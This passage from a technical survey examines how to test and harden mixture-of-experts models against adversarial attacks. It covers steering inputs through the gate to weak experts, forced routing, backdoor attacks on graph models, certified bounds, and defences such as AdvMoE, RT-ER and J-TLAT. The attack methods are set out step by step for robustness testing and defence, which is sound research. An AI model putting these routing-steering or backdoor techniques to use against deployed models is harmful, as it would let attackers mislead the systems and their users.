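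A tester can at least enlarge the samples by writing inputs for neglected experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) does something similar with OLMoE, giving each expert a label that describes what it responds to. Another language model then uses the label to write 20 test sentences. One sentence contains the idiom "the elephant in the room", where the expert should become active at "the" and make "room" more likely. The labels worked well for the 30 experts tested, and the gate almost never selected those experts for sentences written for other experts. The experiment measured how much an expert contributed to the predicted word, not how often it was wrong. If a tester used such sentences to count errors, 20 correct answers would still leave an upper limit of 14% on the expert's error rate.

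In forced routing, the tester switches off the gate and sends all 10,000 inputs to each expert in turn, so every expert is tested on the same large sample. However, specialists do badly on inputs they would never normally receive, as Pavlitska and colleagues expected when they tested their image experts this way. An attacker may also be unable to make the gate send most of these inputs to those experts. In the misrouting that Sun and colleagues analyse, the gate sends an altered input to a new expert because the input contains a strong component of the kind that expert usually handles. Most inputs in forced routing have no such component.

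In a model that runs several experts at once, giving one expert all the weight is also a problem because the later layers receive an output unlike any they were trained on. It would be fairer to force the expert into the selected set and let the gate choose the others.

Forced routing is more informative when the inputs are adversarial. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) reports a test of 48 experts that classify items in a network, such as papers that cite one another. Under a backdoor attack, about 20% of the experts resisted, giving the planted answer less than 20% of the time. The gate sent fewer than 20% of the attacked items to these resistant experts, so it did about as well as choosing at random. Both measurements were needed to show that the model had robust experts but seldom used them. An expert that resists one trigger may still fail against a trigger designed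 for it.

The remaining test attacks the expert only on inputs that an attacker can steer to it. It comes closest to measuring what makes an expert the weakest, but the result depends on the strength of the search. On the video model of Wang and colleagues, plain PGD did far less damage through the gate than their best gate attack, so a tester who used only PGD would have thought the model much safer than it was. The steered test can also miss a sabotaged expert, because the search may never find the trigger or the trigger may exceed the budget.

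### The steered test, step by step

For a model that runs one expert per input, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the $N$ test inputs, the budget, the number of search steps and the number of random starting points before looking at any results.
2. For each expert $i$, search around every input for a change within the budget that makes the gate select that expert, using one of the steering losses described earlier. Check the selection with the model's real gate, and count the inputs that reach the expert, $R_i$.
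3. From each altered input that reached the expert, continue with an attack that raises the expert's error. Reject any step that goes over the budget or makes the gate select another expert. Repeat from several starting points, because the first route into an expert may leave little of the budget for causing an error.
4. Run the final inputs through the unmodified model. Count a failure only if the gate selects expert $i$ and the answer is wrong. Call the total $F_i$.
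5. Report the results for every expert, and give the highest value of $F_i/N$ as the worst result, with its uncertainty.

The share of all inputs that the attacker can defeat through expert $i$ is the product of two rates:

$$\frac{F_i}{N} = \frac{R_i}{N} \times \frac{F_i}{R_i}$$

$R_i/N$ is the share of inputs that reach the expert, and $F_i/R_i$ is its failure rate on those inputs. The table illustrates all three tests with invented numbers for a classifier with four experts and 1,000 test images.

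| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images normally received | 500 | 350 | 149 | 1 |
| Failures on those images | 20 (4%) | 21 (6%) | 9 (6%) | 0 (0%) |
| Failure rate with forced routing | 22% | 30% | 65% | 40% |
| Images steered to the expert, $R_i$ | 900 | 800 | 120 | 600 |
| Failures after steering, $F_i$ | 270 | 280 | 84 | 480 |
| Failure rate on steered images, $F_i/R_i$ | 30% | 35% | 70% | 80% |
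| Share of all images defeated, $F_i/N$ | 27% ± 3 | 28% ± 3 | 8% ± 2 | 48% ± 3 |

Expert 4 poses the greatest danger, because the attacker can steer 60% of images to it and fool it on most of them. Natural traffic doesn't expose this weakness. The model classifies 95% of the unaltered images correctly, and the only one routed to expert 4 is among them. Under forced routing, expert 3 appears weakest, but its failures do little damage because the attacker can steer only 12% of images to it.

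The search also solves the problem of small samples. It supplied 600 images for an expert that normally sees one in a thousand.

The margins in the last row are 95% confidence intervals, and they account only for random variation in which images were in the test set. Because the tester is picking the worst of four results, the intervals should be wider. Dividing the 5% error risk equally among the four experts widens expert 4's margin from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. With hundreds of experts, the highest measured failure rate will tend to overstate that expert's true rate, so the tester should identify the worst expert on half the images and measure its failure rate again on the other half.

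No confidence interval accounts for a weak search, so for these 1,000 images 48% is only a minimum.

An attacker can use a different expert for each image, so to find the total damage, the tester has to count the images on which the attack succeeds through at least one expert. In the example, that could be from 48% to 100% of the images, depending on how much the four sets of failures overlap.

The number of searches grows with the number of experts. The example takes 4,000 searches, but testing each of Kimi K3's 82,432 routed experts on 1,000 inputs would take 82 million. A tester of such a model could examine only a sample of the experts.

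### Proving a limit instead of searching

A developer needs a proof to show that an attack can't do more than a certain amount of damage. Wang and colleagues' CertMoE method offers one for text classifiers. It first certifies a pool of experts that the main routing should not leave, then removes the other experts and certifies the smaller model's answer. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so if each is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, both hold at least 95% of the time.

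Wang and colleagues tested certificates by attacking the model within the limits certified as safe. On a set of film reviews, attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates issued by existing methods, and CertMoE cut that rate to as low as zero. They attribute the failures to the gate, arguing that existing methods assume a fixed path through the network.

This explanation is doubtful. Those methods repeatedly hide random words and take the majority answer. The usual proof works for any model, with or without a gate. The certificate applies only to the majority answer, so attacks on the model's ordinary answer could break "certified" predictions without contradicting the proof. CertMoE may still help determine whether a certificate failed because of the routing or the experts.

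### When an accurate mixture has accurate experts

Separate tests would be unnecessary if good overall accuracy guaranteed good experts. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Le and colleagues worked out how far such a guarantee extends in a simplified setting. They assume that the data come from a true mixture of $k$ experts. For each input, a random draw weighted by the gate selects one of the active experts, and the observed answer is that expert's output plus random noise. A statistician who knows $k$ and the noise level fits a mixture of the same form to $n$ observations. The paper examines how close each fitted expert comes to the true one.

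Similar experts are hard to tell apart. Suppose two experts have equal weights, their outputs for some input are 1.0 and 1.2, and the noise has a variance of 1. The observations then have a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 1.01. If the outputs were 0.9 and 1.3, the mean would be the same and the variance 1.04. A fitted mixture could get each expert's output wrong by 0.1 and still describe the data almost perfectly.

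Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between the outputs of the two most similar experts. The error of the mixture as a whole shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, however small $\Delta$ is. When all the experts run on every input, the bound on the error of the individual experts is larger:

$$\Delta^{-(2k-2)} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

With four experts, halving $\Delta$ makes this bound 64 times as large, and offsetting the increase takes more than 4,000 times as much data. If only $K$ experts run at a time, with $K$ at least 2, the exponent becomes $2K-2$ under some further conditions, so with two active experts, halving $\Delta$ makes the bound only four times as large.

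When a single expert runs, $\Delta$ drops out. Each expert in an accurate mixture is then guaranteed to be accurate only on the inputs the gate sends it. Extending this guarantee to all inputs requires additional conditions, including enough exposure to each expert. Steering sends an expert inputs from outside its usual region, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The theory is therefore a reason to trust the natural-traffic result for what it measures, but not a reason to skip the steered test.

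Nguyen and colleagues prove upper limits on the error, so real experts may have smaller errors. Their setting also differs from most working models, which add up the experts' outputs instead of picking one at random. Adding the outputs makes it even harder to judge experts separately. With equal weights, outputs of 1.0 and 1.2 give the same sum as 0.9 and 1.3, so one expert's error can cancel another's. Testing one expert alone might then reveal an error that doesn't affect the model's answer until an attacker replaces one of the two experts.

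### Is an expert the right unit to test?

Separate tests are easiest to interpret if each expert has a distinct function. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for this specialization in six language models. They scored every neuron inside the experts by how much it added to the layer's output, taking into account the gate's weight for its expert. They then picked the top 6.25% of neurons for each of nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

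Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different groups. The models therefore have specialised parts, but those parts only loosely follow the boundaries between experts. For a typical group, 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons important to that group alone, but the same experts also held neurons important to other groups.

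An expert that does well on mathematics may fail on code because it relies on different neurons there. The test format also matters. Top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for written answers on the same subjects overlapped by 35% on average, while two samples in the same format overlapped by 61 to 67%. Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but they leave much of what an expert does when writing untested.

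*RouterInterp* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the gate. For each expert, it finds the 20 text features that best predict when the gate will select that expert, and groups them by meaning. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE, whereas an expert with a single topic would have one.

This makes the required sample sizes even larger. Ten test inputs can't cover 11 groups. To show with 95% confidence that an expert fails on less than 1% of the inputs in each group, a tester would need 299 correct answers per group, or 3,289 for one expert.

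### Combinations of experts

Even perfect tests of single experts would not cover what experts do together. A layer that selects 8 of 256 experts, as A.X K2's layers do, has this many possible selections:

$$\binom{256}{8} = \frac{256!}{8!\; 248!} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

If a layer has about $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ possible expert selections, trying each one once on a single input would take 13 years at a million selections per second. Two such layers have about $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ joint selections.

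Testing each expert separately can miss errors that appear when experts are combined, because the later layers process the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Suppose one expert outputs 0 and another outputs 2. The rest of the network answers correctly for values near 0 or 2, but not for 1. Each expert passes its own test, but an equal mix of the two gives 1, and the model answers wrongly. This can't happen if the experts are complete classifiers and the model averages their class probabilities, because a class that ranks first for every expert also ranks first in the average.

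Engineers who test ordinary software have the same problem of too many combinations, and often test every pair of settings instead. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes *DeepCT*, which applies a related idea to neurons by looking for inputs that activate combinations of them layer by layer. Covering every pair of experts is manageable. There are 32,640 pairs among 256 experts, and each selection of eight contains 28 of them, so covering them all takes at least 1,166 selections. But this test could miss a failure that needs three particular experts.

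Most possible selections of experts probably never occur. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that although experts in six language models overlap considerably, the ones that the gate picks together form coherent sets. Random selections would therefore poorly represent what the model does in use. It would make more sense to record and test the sets that the gate selects during steering attacks.

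CertMoE estimates each expert's chance of selection separately instead of considering every set of experts, which also reduces the number of possible selections. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 60 experts, a pool of 12 experts reduces that number from 487,635 to 495.

### Coverage measures

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted this to neural networks. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

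$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\, n : \text{out}(n, x) > t \ \text{for some } x \in T \,\}\big|}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

Ten random inputs ran every line of the networks' code but activated at most 34% of the neurons. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits activated only 57.7 to 83.6%, depending on the network.

DeepXplore alters inputs to activate new neurons and to make several networks for the same task disagree, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong. It found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving network turned into a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. The goal of activating new neurons made the altered inputs more varied but reduced the number of disagreements. In one run on MNIST, Pei and colleagues found 776 disagreements with this goal and 871 without it.

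Critics soon questioned how much coverage helps find errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by the adversarial search that accompanied it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that raising coverage doesn't help make a network more robust.

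Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test of the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. They modified two standard attacks to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attacks' success in only 2 of 64 comparisons and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

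Results for language models are not much better. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several coverage measures and found them useful for judging how varied a test set is. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The measures mostly responded to novelty. Many of them are also too slow for large models, according to *RACC* (2026), which measures coverage of the model's internal representations instead of single neurons.

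Recent papers use the phrase "expert coverage" with a different meaning. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) uses coverage to choose which experts to delete. In *ConMoE* (2026), which also compresses models, an expert is well covered if the smaller model keeps a similar one.

A coverage measure for testing could count the experts that at least one test input reaches. Experts are much larger and fewer than neurons, so a tester could aim for 100%, and a low figure would show that parts of the model had never run during testing. Even full coverage would be weak evidence that the experts are reliable, since one correct answer is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Reporting how many steered inputs reached each expert and how many attacks it withstood would be more useful.

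## Making the gate steadier and every expert robust

A developer who finds a weak expert within an attacker's reach can make the gate's routing harder to change, so that fewer altered inputs reach the expert, or train the expert until an attacker gains little by reaching it. Changing only the gate is usually simpler, but the expert stays weak, and a better attack could still reach it.

### Running every expert

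A soft gate averages all the experts' outputs, so a tiny change to the input can't replace one expert's answer with another's. In the truck example from the first section, the attacker's change lowered the soft gate's output only from 0.57 to 0.52.

How much this helps depends on the size of the gate scores, because a soft gate that has learned to give nearly all the weight to one expert behaves almost like a hard gate. If training made every score in that example ten times as large, the same change to the input would cut the soft gate's output from 0.82 to 0.39.

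Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, tested soft gating as a defence on CIFAR-10. Their model averages the class scores of nine ResNet-18 experts. They first train one expert on clean images, four on images altered by FGSM (a single-step attack) and four on images altered by PGD, varying attack strength at random. They then train the gate and all nine experts together on batches that contain the clean, FGSM and PGD versions of each image.

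The attacker in their tests knows the whole model and follows the gradient through the gate and every expert. A soft gate makes this easier to do properly because its weights change smoothly. At a budget of 8/255, the mixture classified 64.37% of images correctly under 50-step PGD, compared with 58.26% for a single ResNet-18 trained on PGD images. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 91.19% compared with 87.99%.

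The robust accuracy figures are probably much too high. In the same tests, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 37% accuracy under PGD, and seven undefended public networks kept 38 to 47%. PGD normally brings the accuracy of such models close to zero, so the attack must have been far weaker than it should have been. An additional "adaptive" attack averages the gradient over the randomness in a model, but this model classifies images deterministically, so the attack amounts to ordinary PGD with 100 steps. The mixture may be more robust than the single network, but these tests can't show by how much.

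Soft gating also gives up the main advantage of a mixture, which is that it saves computation by running only a few experts. Meymani and Razavi-Far needed about 240 GPU-hours for training, and their model takes roughly nine times as much computation to classify an image as a single expert does. If Kimi K3 ran all 896 routed experts in a layer instead of 16, the computation for those experts would grow 56-fold. Steering is also still possible, because an attacker can raise a weak expert's weight. Meymani and Razavi-Far's model averages raw class scores, so one very confident expert can outweigh the others.

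### Bounding the gate's scores

Another approach keeps the hard selection but changes how the gate computes its scores. An ordinary score, $s_i \cdot x$, grows with the length of the input and with the length of the expert's gate vector. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, limit both effects. Their gate first compresses its input to a short list of numbers, $q$, usually only two. Each expert has one or more anchors $k_i$ of the same size, and with a single anchor the score is

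$$z_i = u(\|q\|)\; v(\|k_i\|)\; \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $q$ and the anchor. The factor $u$ stays between 0 and 2 in their experiments, however long $q$ is. The factor $v$ is $1 + (\|k_i\| - 1)/4$, so doubling an anchor's length from 1 to 2 raises the score by 25% instead of 100%.

To test stability, they added random noise to the gate's input in versions of OLMoE they had trained from scratch. With the ordinary gate, the top expert stayed the same 97.4% of the time. Bounded scoring raised this to 98.5%, which means 43% fewer switches. When they compressed the input to two numbers without bounding the scores, the top expert stayed the same only 67.3% of the time. Adding the bound brought this back to 98.5%.

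Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because most of its effect on the gate margin cancels out. OLMoE's gate takes 2,048 numbers as input. If the two experts' gate vectors differ by the same amount in every entry, an attacker who changes each number by 0.02 in the worst direction moves an ordinary gate's margin about 45 times as far as typical noise of that size ($\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$). A real attacker has to change the gate's input through the earlier layers and may not achieve this, but a gate that withstands the noise could still be easy to steer.

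The geometry is another reason for doubt. With one anchor per expert, $u$ multiplies every expert's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect which expert scores highest. If the anchors have equal lengths, $v$ doesn't either, and the routing boundaries are the same as those of an ordinary gate with the same anchors. Bounding the scores can then help only by changing where training places the anchors.

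Yang and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound on the scores, but only for $q$ above a minimum length, because a tiny change can make a very short $q$ point in another direction. Their main aim was better accuracy, and an image classifier with the new gate got 76.58% of ImageNet pictures right, compared with 74.12% for the ordinary gate. In the language model, generating each token took about 8% longer.

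### Teaching the gate to prefer robust experts

Feng and colleagues found that their mixture for network data had some robust experts but its gate seldom chose them. Their defence, RGMoE, first trains the experts to rely on different neighbours of each item, so that a planted or altered neighbour is unlikely to mislead all of them. It then retrains the gate, using disagreement between experts as a sign of tampering.

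For each item $v$, the method compares every expert's predicted probabilities $y^n$ with the average prediction $\bar{y}$:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(y^n \,\|\, \bar{y}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Items whose total is more than one standard deviation above the mean count as suspicious. The gate learns to reproduce the experts' average prediction for these items instead of their labels, which an attacker may have planted.

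Suppose three experts give a planted label a probability of 0.9 and a robust fourth expert gives it 0.1, for an average of 0.7. The gate has to give the robust expert a weight of 25%, only an equal share, to reproduce that average when all four run. An optional step therefore lowers the probability of the experts' preferred label before training the gate. Halving the 0.7 and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one would make the target 0.54 and raise the robust expert's weight to 45%.

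On a large network of scientific papers, one backdoor attack succeeded 99.60% of the time against an ordinary model and 0.03% of the time against RGMoE, with no loss of accuracy on clean items. The defence needed many experts, though. With 12 instead of 48, another backdoor attack succeeded more than a quarter of the time on three of the four datasets. RGMoE also helped much less when the attacker added or deleted links. With 10% of the links changed, its accuracy on the scientific papers was 39.94%, compared with 34.52% for the ordinary model, which scored 64.45% without an attack.

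Feng and colleagues used existing attacks in these comparisons, not ones designed to defeat RGMoE. An attacker who knew the defence could look for changes that mislead all the experts in the same way, so that the items would not look suspicious. Warren He and colleagues' attack similarly made specialist digit classifiers agree on a wrong answer.

### Training the gate and the experts in turn

Adversarial training can strengthen the gate and the experts together, but ordinary adversarial training works poorly on mixture-of-experts models. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yihua Zhang and colleagues found that training the experts could make the gates lose some of the steadiness they had gained. Their 2023 method, AdvMoE, alternates between training the gates and training the experts in small steps so that each can keep adapting to the other.

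Each step draws two separate batches of images. The method alters the first batch with PGD and adjusts the gates while the experts stay fixed. It then alters the second batch, using the updated model, and adjusts the experts while the gates stay fixed. If $\phi$ stands for the gates' parameters and $\psi$ for the experts', the aim is

$$\min_{\psi} \; \ell\big(\psi, \phi^*(\psi)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \ell(\psi, \phi)$$

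The method searches for experts that work well once the gates have adapted to them. It uses the TRADES loss $\ell$, which adds the error on the clean image to the largest difference the attack can cause between the outputs for the clean and altered images. Yihua Zhang and colleagues have no proof that the alternation converges, but it did in their experiments.

On CIFAR-10, with two experts per layer of a ResNet-18, the method raised robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training from 45.57% to 51.83% under PGD and from 40.42% to 45.13% under AutoAttack. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly, and results varied less between training runs. In a wider network, the gain was 9.0 points under PGD but only 4.8 under AutoAttack, so the PGD figure overstates the improvement.

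An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 50.13% under PGD and 44.72% under AutoAttack, slightly below the mixture, while using more than three times as much computation per image. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored higher under PGD, at 44.64% to the mixture's 43.32%.

AdvMoE roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It also worked less well with ten experts, which Yihua Zhang and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of routes the gates have to learn. The main results provide little evidence about neglected experts, because with two experts per layer there is only one alternative to the gate's choice. The method trains an expert only on images that the gate sends to it, possibly after an attack, and does nothing to train the experts that the gate doesn't choose.

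### Training the gate's second choice

Xu Zhang and colleagues developed RT-ER partly in response to the sudden drop in accuracy described in the first section, which was more than 20 percentage points on clean images and more than 10 on attacked ones. The method is meant to ensure that the next expert in line is robust before the gate switches to it.

For each altered image, the method identifies the expert with the second-largest gate weight, $f_2$, and adds a term for it to the usual loss:

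$$\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\, f_2(x)\big)$$

The first part is the whole model's error on the altered image. The second part grows when the second-choice expert's output differs between the altered and clean images. For a gate that selects several experts, the method adds the highest-ranked expert that the gate did not select.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four experts. The last three columns use 50-step PGD at a budget of 8/255.

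| Training | Experts run | Clean | Whole model attacked | Experts attacked | Gate attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 1 | 79.08% | 53.74% | 73.85% | 78.91% |
| RT-ER | 1 | 77.81% | 69.09% | 75.71% | 72.28% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 2 | 79.20% | 54.65% | 74.66% | 76.09% |
| RT-ER | 2 | 78.78% | 70.05% | 76.20% | 72.35% |

Robust accuracy against PGD attacks on the whole model rose by more than 15 points, and the sudden drops during training disappeared. In the model that runs one expert, accuracy under the gate attack fell from 78.91% to 72.28%. The added term does not reward a steadier gate, so there was no particular reason for that figure to improve.

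PGD is unreliable on hard gates, so the other attacks are an important check. Replacing the hard gate with a soft one during the attack hardly changed RT-ER's accuracy, which was 68.96%. AutoAttack lowered it to 54.36%. Zhang and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for ordinary adversarial training, but they do for TRADES, which scored 38.90%. RT-ER led TRADES by 16.6 points under PGD and 15.5 under AutoAttack, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

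The AutoAttack results also suggest that the method works for the intended reason. With TRADES, attacking the whole model left 38.90% accuracy, while attacking only the gate left 56.84%. With RT-ER, the figures were 54.36% and 54.84%. The attacker therefore gained little by switching an image to another expert and then fooling that expert, although the gate was no better protected than with TRADES.

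A weakness of the added term is that it rewards consistent answers even when they are wrong, and an expert learns to be right only from inputs on which the gate selects it. If the second-choice expert calls a truck a bird both before and after the attack, the term is zero. It would also be zero for an expert that gave every image the same answer. This may be what happened when Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 6 to 9 and the model's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

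The paper is also inconsistent about which experts the method trains. The main text includes the term only for the second-choice expert, whereas the appendix sums it over all the experts. The appendix's version would train every expert but lose the low training overhead that the paper claims.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy on clean images by averaging a standard mixture with a robust one. With 70% of the weight on the robust mixture and the two trained together, the combined model reached 92.29% accuracy on clean images and 54.55% under AutoAttack. But its accuracy fell to 45.55% on images made by running AutoAttack against the standard mixture alone, so the attack on the combined model had missed many errors. The combined model also has to run both mixtures for every image.

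### What the certified bound guarantees

Zhang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about how far an input can change before the model's answer does. Let $F^{(y)}$ be the model's output for the correct class $y$ and $F^{(k)}$ its output for another class. Let $a_i(x)$ be expert $i$'s gate weight, $r_i$ the Lipschitz constant of that weight, $L_i$ the Lipschitz constant of the expert and $M_i$ the largest value of its output for the correct class, which is at most 1. The theorem states that no change smaller than

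$$\epsilon = \min_{k \ne y} \frac{F^{(y)}(x) - F^{(k)}(x)}{\sum_i \big( r_i M_i + a_i(x)\, L_i \big)}$$

can alter the answer. The numerator is the model's lead over the closest rival class. In the denominator, $r_i M_i$ allows for the gate moving weight to or from expert $i$, and $a_i(x) L_i$ allows for changes in the expert's own output.

The theorem assumes that the gate's weights have a finite Lipschitz constant. The models in the experiments run only the top one or two experts, so an expert's weight can jump to or from zero at a routing boundary, and no finite $r_i$ exists. The bound could apply to a soft gate, but not to the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and they report no certified distance for any of them.

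The bound is also too large by a factor of about two, because the proof limits how far the correct class's output can fall but ignores how far another class's can rise. Suppose a single expert gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each probability can change by at most 1 per unit of change in the input. The formula gives a safe distance of 0.2, but the classes can tie at a distance of 0.1, where both probabilities are 0.5. The paper's second theorem, for the combined model, counts both changes. If the robust mixture has all the weight and the gate is constant, as it is in this example, the theorem gives the correct distance of 0.1.

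Zhang and colleagues read the formula as a reason to make every expert robust, but for steering attacks it gives more reason to make the gate steadier. An expert with no weight on the original input contributes nothing through $L_i$, however fragile it is. It contributes only through $r_i M_i$, which already allows for its worst possible output. With this kind of proof, a developer can protect against such an expert only by limiting how fast the gate can shift weight to it.

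### Finding weak experts by attacking the gate

J-TLAT, a method from the video study by Wang and colleagues, uses steering to identify which experts need training. Each pass through the training data has three steps.

1. The method alters clips to disturb the gate and trains the gate to keep its original choice.
2. It attacks the gate again, this time pulling each clip towards the expert with the lowest weight. It takes the two experts that the gate now ranks highest, attacks them directly and trains them to classify the altered clips correctly.
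3. It attacks the whole model and trains all its parts together.

The losses in all three steps include the sensitivity term from the attacks described earlier, which training lowers rather than raises. Unlike RT-ER, the second step uses the correct label, so an expert can't minimize the loss by being consistently wrong.

The next table compares J-TLAT with ordinary adversarial training and with TLAT, which uses the same sensitivity term but trains only the whole model. The figures are for four 3D ResNet experts and a budget of 8/255.

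| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Steered gate attack | Joint attack with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 49.23% | 19.23% | 21.43% | 18.24% | 6.15% |
| TLAT | 51.65% | 30.22% | 22.64% | 26.37% | 9.78% |
| J-TLAT | 54.29% | 36.37% | 34.29% | 51.87% | 33.96% |

Most of the improvement came from J-TLAT's separate steps for the gate and the experts. TLAT raised accuracy under the joint attack by less than four points, and J-TLAT raised it by another 24. Some of that second gain may come from more training, since J-TLAT updates the model three times where TLAT updates it once. With a budget of 14/255, J-TLAT kept 21.98% accuracy under the joint attack, compared with 5.17% for ordinary adversarial training.

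The joint attack lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 15 points more than AutoAttack did. For J-TLAT the difference was only 0.3 points, so attacking through the gate gave almost no extra advantage. Attacking the gate alone lowered the J-TLAT model's accuracy by just 2.4 points, and increasing the budget to 14/255 made no difference.

A gate that always picked the same expert would also be perfectly steady, so a developer should check that the trained gate still uses several. The joint attack is also a limited test, because it closely resembles the attacks used in training and always steers clips towards the lowest-weighted expert. The test in the previous section steers every input to each expert in turn, so it might find a weakness that this attack misses.

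Running a J-TLAT model takes no more compute than running an ordinary mixture, and 62% less than running the dense network that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Training takes more compute, probably two to three times as much as ordinary adversarial training, because each pass includes three rounds of attack and training.

### Experts that are neither first nor second choice

The methods differ most in what they do for an expert that the gate ranks low on a given input.

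| Method | What it strengthens | Main extra cost | Attacks used in tests | Does it train a low-ranked expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gating | The average of all experts | Runs every expert | White-box PGD through the gate | Yes, in proportion to its weight |
| Bounded scoring | The gate's stability | About 8% slower text generation | Random noise only | No |
| RGMoE | The gate's preference for robust experts | Compares all experts in training | Existing graph attacks | No, but the gate may learn to select it if it is robust |
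| AdvMoE | The gate and the selected experts | About twice the training | White-box PGD and AutoAttack | No |
| RT-ER | The selected expert and the next in line | One more expert per training image | White-box PGD and AutoAttack, including attacks on the gate | Only in the appendix's version |
| J-TLAT | The gate, two experts after an attack, and the whole model | Two or three times the training (estimate) | White-box attacks, including steering | Yes, if the attack lifts it into the top two |

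An expert that ranks third for one image may rank first or second for another, so RT-ER doesn't necessarily leave it untrained. But suppose an expert is among the top two for only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. RT-ER then trains it on the same 50 or so images in every pass, while an attacker might be able to send it thousands of others. This problem grows with the number of experts. For each token in a layer of Kimi K3, RT-ER's rule would cover the 16 selected experts and the 17th-ranked one, and leave out the other 879.

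J-TLAT does better because its attack deliberately moves the lowest-ranked expert up the gate's ranking. Even so, its loss multiplies each expert's error by the gate's weight for that expert, so an expert that barely enters the top two receives little training. Making the gate steadier also makes it harder to make every expert robust, because the training attack can then lift a neglected expert into the top two less often. That expert may stay weak, and a stronger attack could still steer inputs to it.

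A simple alternative would be to pick one unselected expert at random for each training input and train it on the correct label under attack. With four experts and one selected, each expert would receive a third of the inputs it now misses. In a layer of Kimi K3, each expert would receive only one in 880 of the tokens it now misses, but that could still be a lot of data over a full training run. Load balancing can't replace this training, because it evens out how often the gate uses each expert without teaching the expert to handle other inputs. Safety training in the shared experts, as in SEAL, can't replace it either, because it leaves the routed experts unchanged.

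Training every expert on every kind of input would also make the experts more alike. This makes routing boundaries safer but gives up some of the benefit of specialisation. Zhang and Wang's image classifiers had the same trade-off. Those with less specialised experts did better under the steered attack but worse under ordinary AutoAttack.
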